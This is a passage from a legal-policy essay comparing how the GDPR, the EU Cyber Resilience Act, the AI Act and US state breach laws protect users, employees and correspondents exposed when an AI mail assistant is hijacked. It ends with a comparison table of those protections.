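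Article 25 makes something like least privilege a legal duty, so Ana's mail company would have trouble justifying default access to all her old mail for an assistant that only summarises new mail. The weakness is that the company itself describes the assistant's purpose. If it says the assistant exists to answer any question about the mailbox, access to the whole mailbox starts to look necessary. A regulator would then have to argue that the company may not switch on an assistant with such a broad purpose by default, which is harder to win.

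In December 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €251 million over the 2018 theft of Facebook login tokens, €240 million of it for breaches of Article 25. The flaw came from a video upload tool that Facebook had added in 2017 and that interacted badly with an existing feature. Meta said it would appeal. About 3 million of the 29 million affected accounts were in Europe, so the fine came to roughly €84 per European account, though the owners received none of it.

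For work accounts, the employer usually decides how staff data is used, and the assistant's supplier acts on its instructions. Article 32 binds both, but Article 25 binds only the employer, which may know much less about the risk than the supplier does.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 comes closest to a direct rule about attack surfaces. It covers hardware and software that firms supply commercially in the EU, even for free. Manufacturers must ensure that products are "made available on the market with a secure by default configuration" and "designed, developed and produced to limit attack surfaces, including external interfaces".

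A mail app has a larger attack surface if its assistant can email anyone by default than if that ability starts switched off. A regulator could reasonably ask why the larger attack surface was necessary. However, the Act requires manufacturers to "limit" attack surfaces, not "minimise" them, and it doesn't require new features to start switched off. Each manufacturer applies the requirements based on its own risk assessment, so the mail company could argue that its filters and approval steps limit the exposure enough.

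The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The design requirements apply from 11 December 2027, and cover products already on the market only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date. According to the Act's preamble, new features tend to broaden the attack surface, and an update counts as a substantial modification if it changes what a product does and raises its security risk. Giving an old mail app an assistant that can send messages would very likely qualify.

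The Act covers cloud services only in part. It includes processing on remote servers if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer designed the software or is responsible for it. The servers behind Ana's mail app would normally meet this test. A mail service that exists only as a website probably wouldn't, though a separate EU directive on network security, NIS2, puts duties on many cloud services and social networks. It is less certain whether the Act covers a model that the mail company rents from another developer.

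### The AI Act and hijacked agents

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the EU's AI Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse of AI agents. Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that are part of certain regulated products or intended for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Neither a mail assistant nor an account recovery tool obviously falls into one of those areas.

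Even for a high-risk system, the Act requires the provider to make it resist attack. A firm that uses the system, which the Act calls a deployer, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works, keep logs, and suspend it if it appears to present a risk. These duties might shorten an attack, but they don't require the deployer to consider whether the agent needed so many powers.

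Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 could classify more assistants as high-risk. A general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in all its materials, and a disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't be enough. But a mail company could meet that condition by telling users throughout those materials not to screen job applicants with its assistant, which wouldn't make Ana's mailbox any more secure.

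The 2026 amendments don't close the gap either. They delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. They also require a provider to share known limitations and allow tests when a firm turns the provider's system into a high-risk one, unless the provider had clearly ruled out that use. This could help the firm learn about a model's weaknesses, but again only for high-risk systems.

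Makers of the most powerful models face broader expectations. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for them calls for extensive measures against misuse and tests of how a model behaves once it has tools. The four risks it requires them to address are large-scale threats such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so one leaked mailbox would hardly count. Gardhouse and colleagues are right about the AI Act, but the practical gap in Europe is smaller than their criticism might suggest, because Article 32 of the GDPR applies to a hijacked assistant whatever its category under the Act.

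### What breach notices reveal

Every US state requires firms to tell people about certain data breaches, and some states publish the notices. The public might not know how long the Instagram breach went unnoticed if Maine hadn't published its notice. But these laws don't require a firm to publish its test results or explain why its monitoring failed. They also don't address people whose data was exposed but who weren't attacked.

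Most state laws apply only to listed kinds of information, such as Social Security numbers, bank details and, in many states, passwords. Ordinary letters usually aren't on the list, so if an attacker took only the brother's letters from Ana's mailbox, her mail company would often have no duty to tell him.

The GDPR requires a firm to report a breach to its regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the firm must also tell the people affected, whether or not they are customers. If contacting each of them would take disproportionate effort, it must instead make a public announcement or inform them in an equally effective way. Reports to regulators generally stay confidential, so Europe has no full public equivalent of Maine's list of breaches.

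None of these duties covers a flaw, such as EchoLeak, that researchers find and the firm fixes before anyone exploits it. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will change this by requiring manufacturers to publish information about vulnerabilities once an update has fixed them. This should make it easier to count flaws in AI features, but not the people they harm.

### Who gets protection

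The table compares the laws for the four groups of exposed people. Its entries on the FTC are predictions, because the agency has not yet brought a public case about an AI feature of this kind.

| | Users whose feature is on by default | Employees | Account owners who never use the feature | People who write to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC unfairness test | Yes, if the firm hid the feature, the risk or the off switch | Possibly | Yes; they have the strongest case | Probably, on the reasoning in *Accusearch* |
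| GDPR | Yes | Yes, but the duty about defaults falls on the employer | Yes | Yes, without any contract |
| Cyber Resilience Act, from December 2027 | Yes, if the feature is part of an app or device | Yes, with some room for custom business products | Yes, if account recovery is part of the app | Indirectly, through safer products |
| AI Act | Very little, unless the system is high-risk | A little more; employers must tell staff about high-risk systems | Very little | Very little |
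| US state breach laws | A notice afterwards, for listed data | A notice afterwards, for listed data | A notice afterwards, for listed data | Seldom, because letters usually aren't listed |
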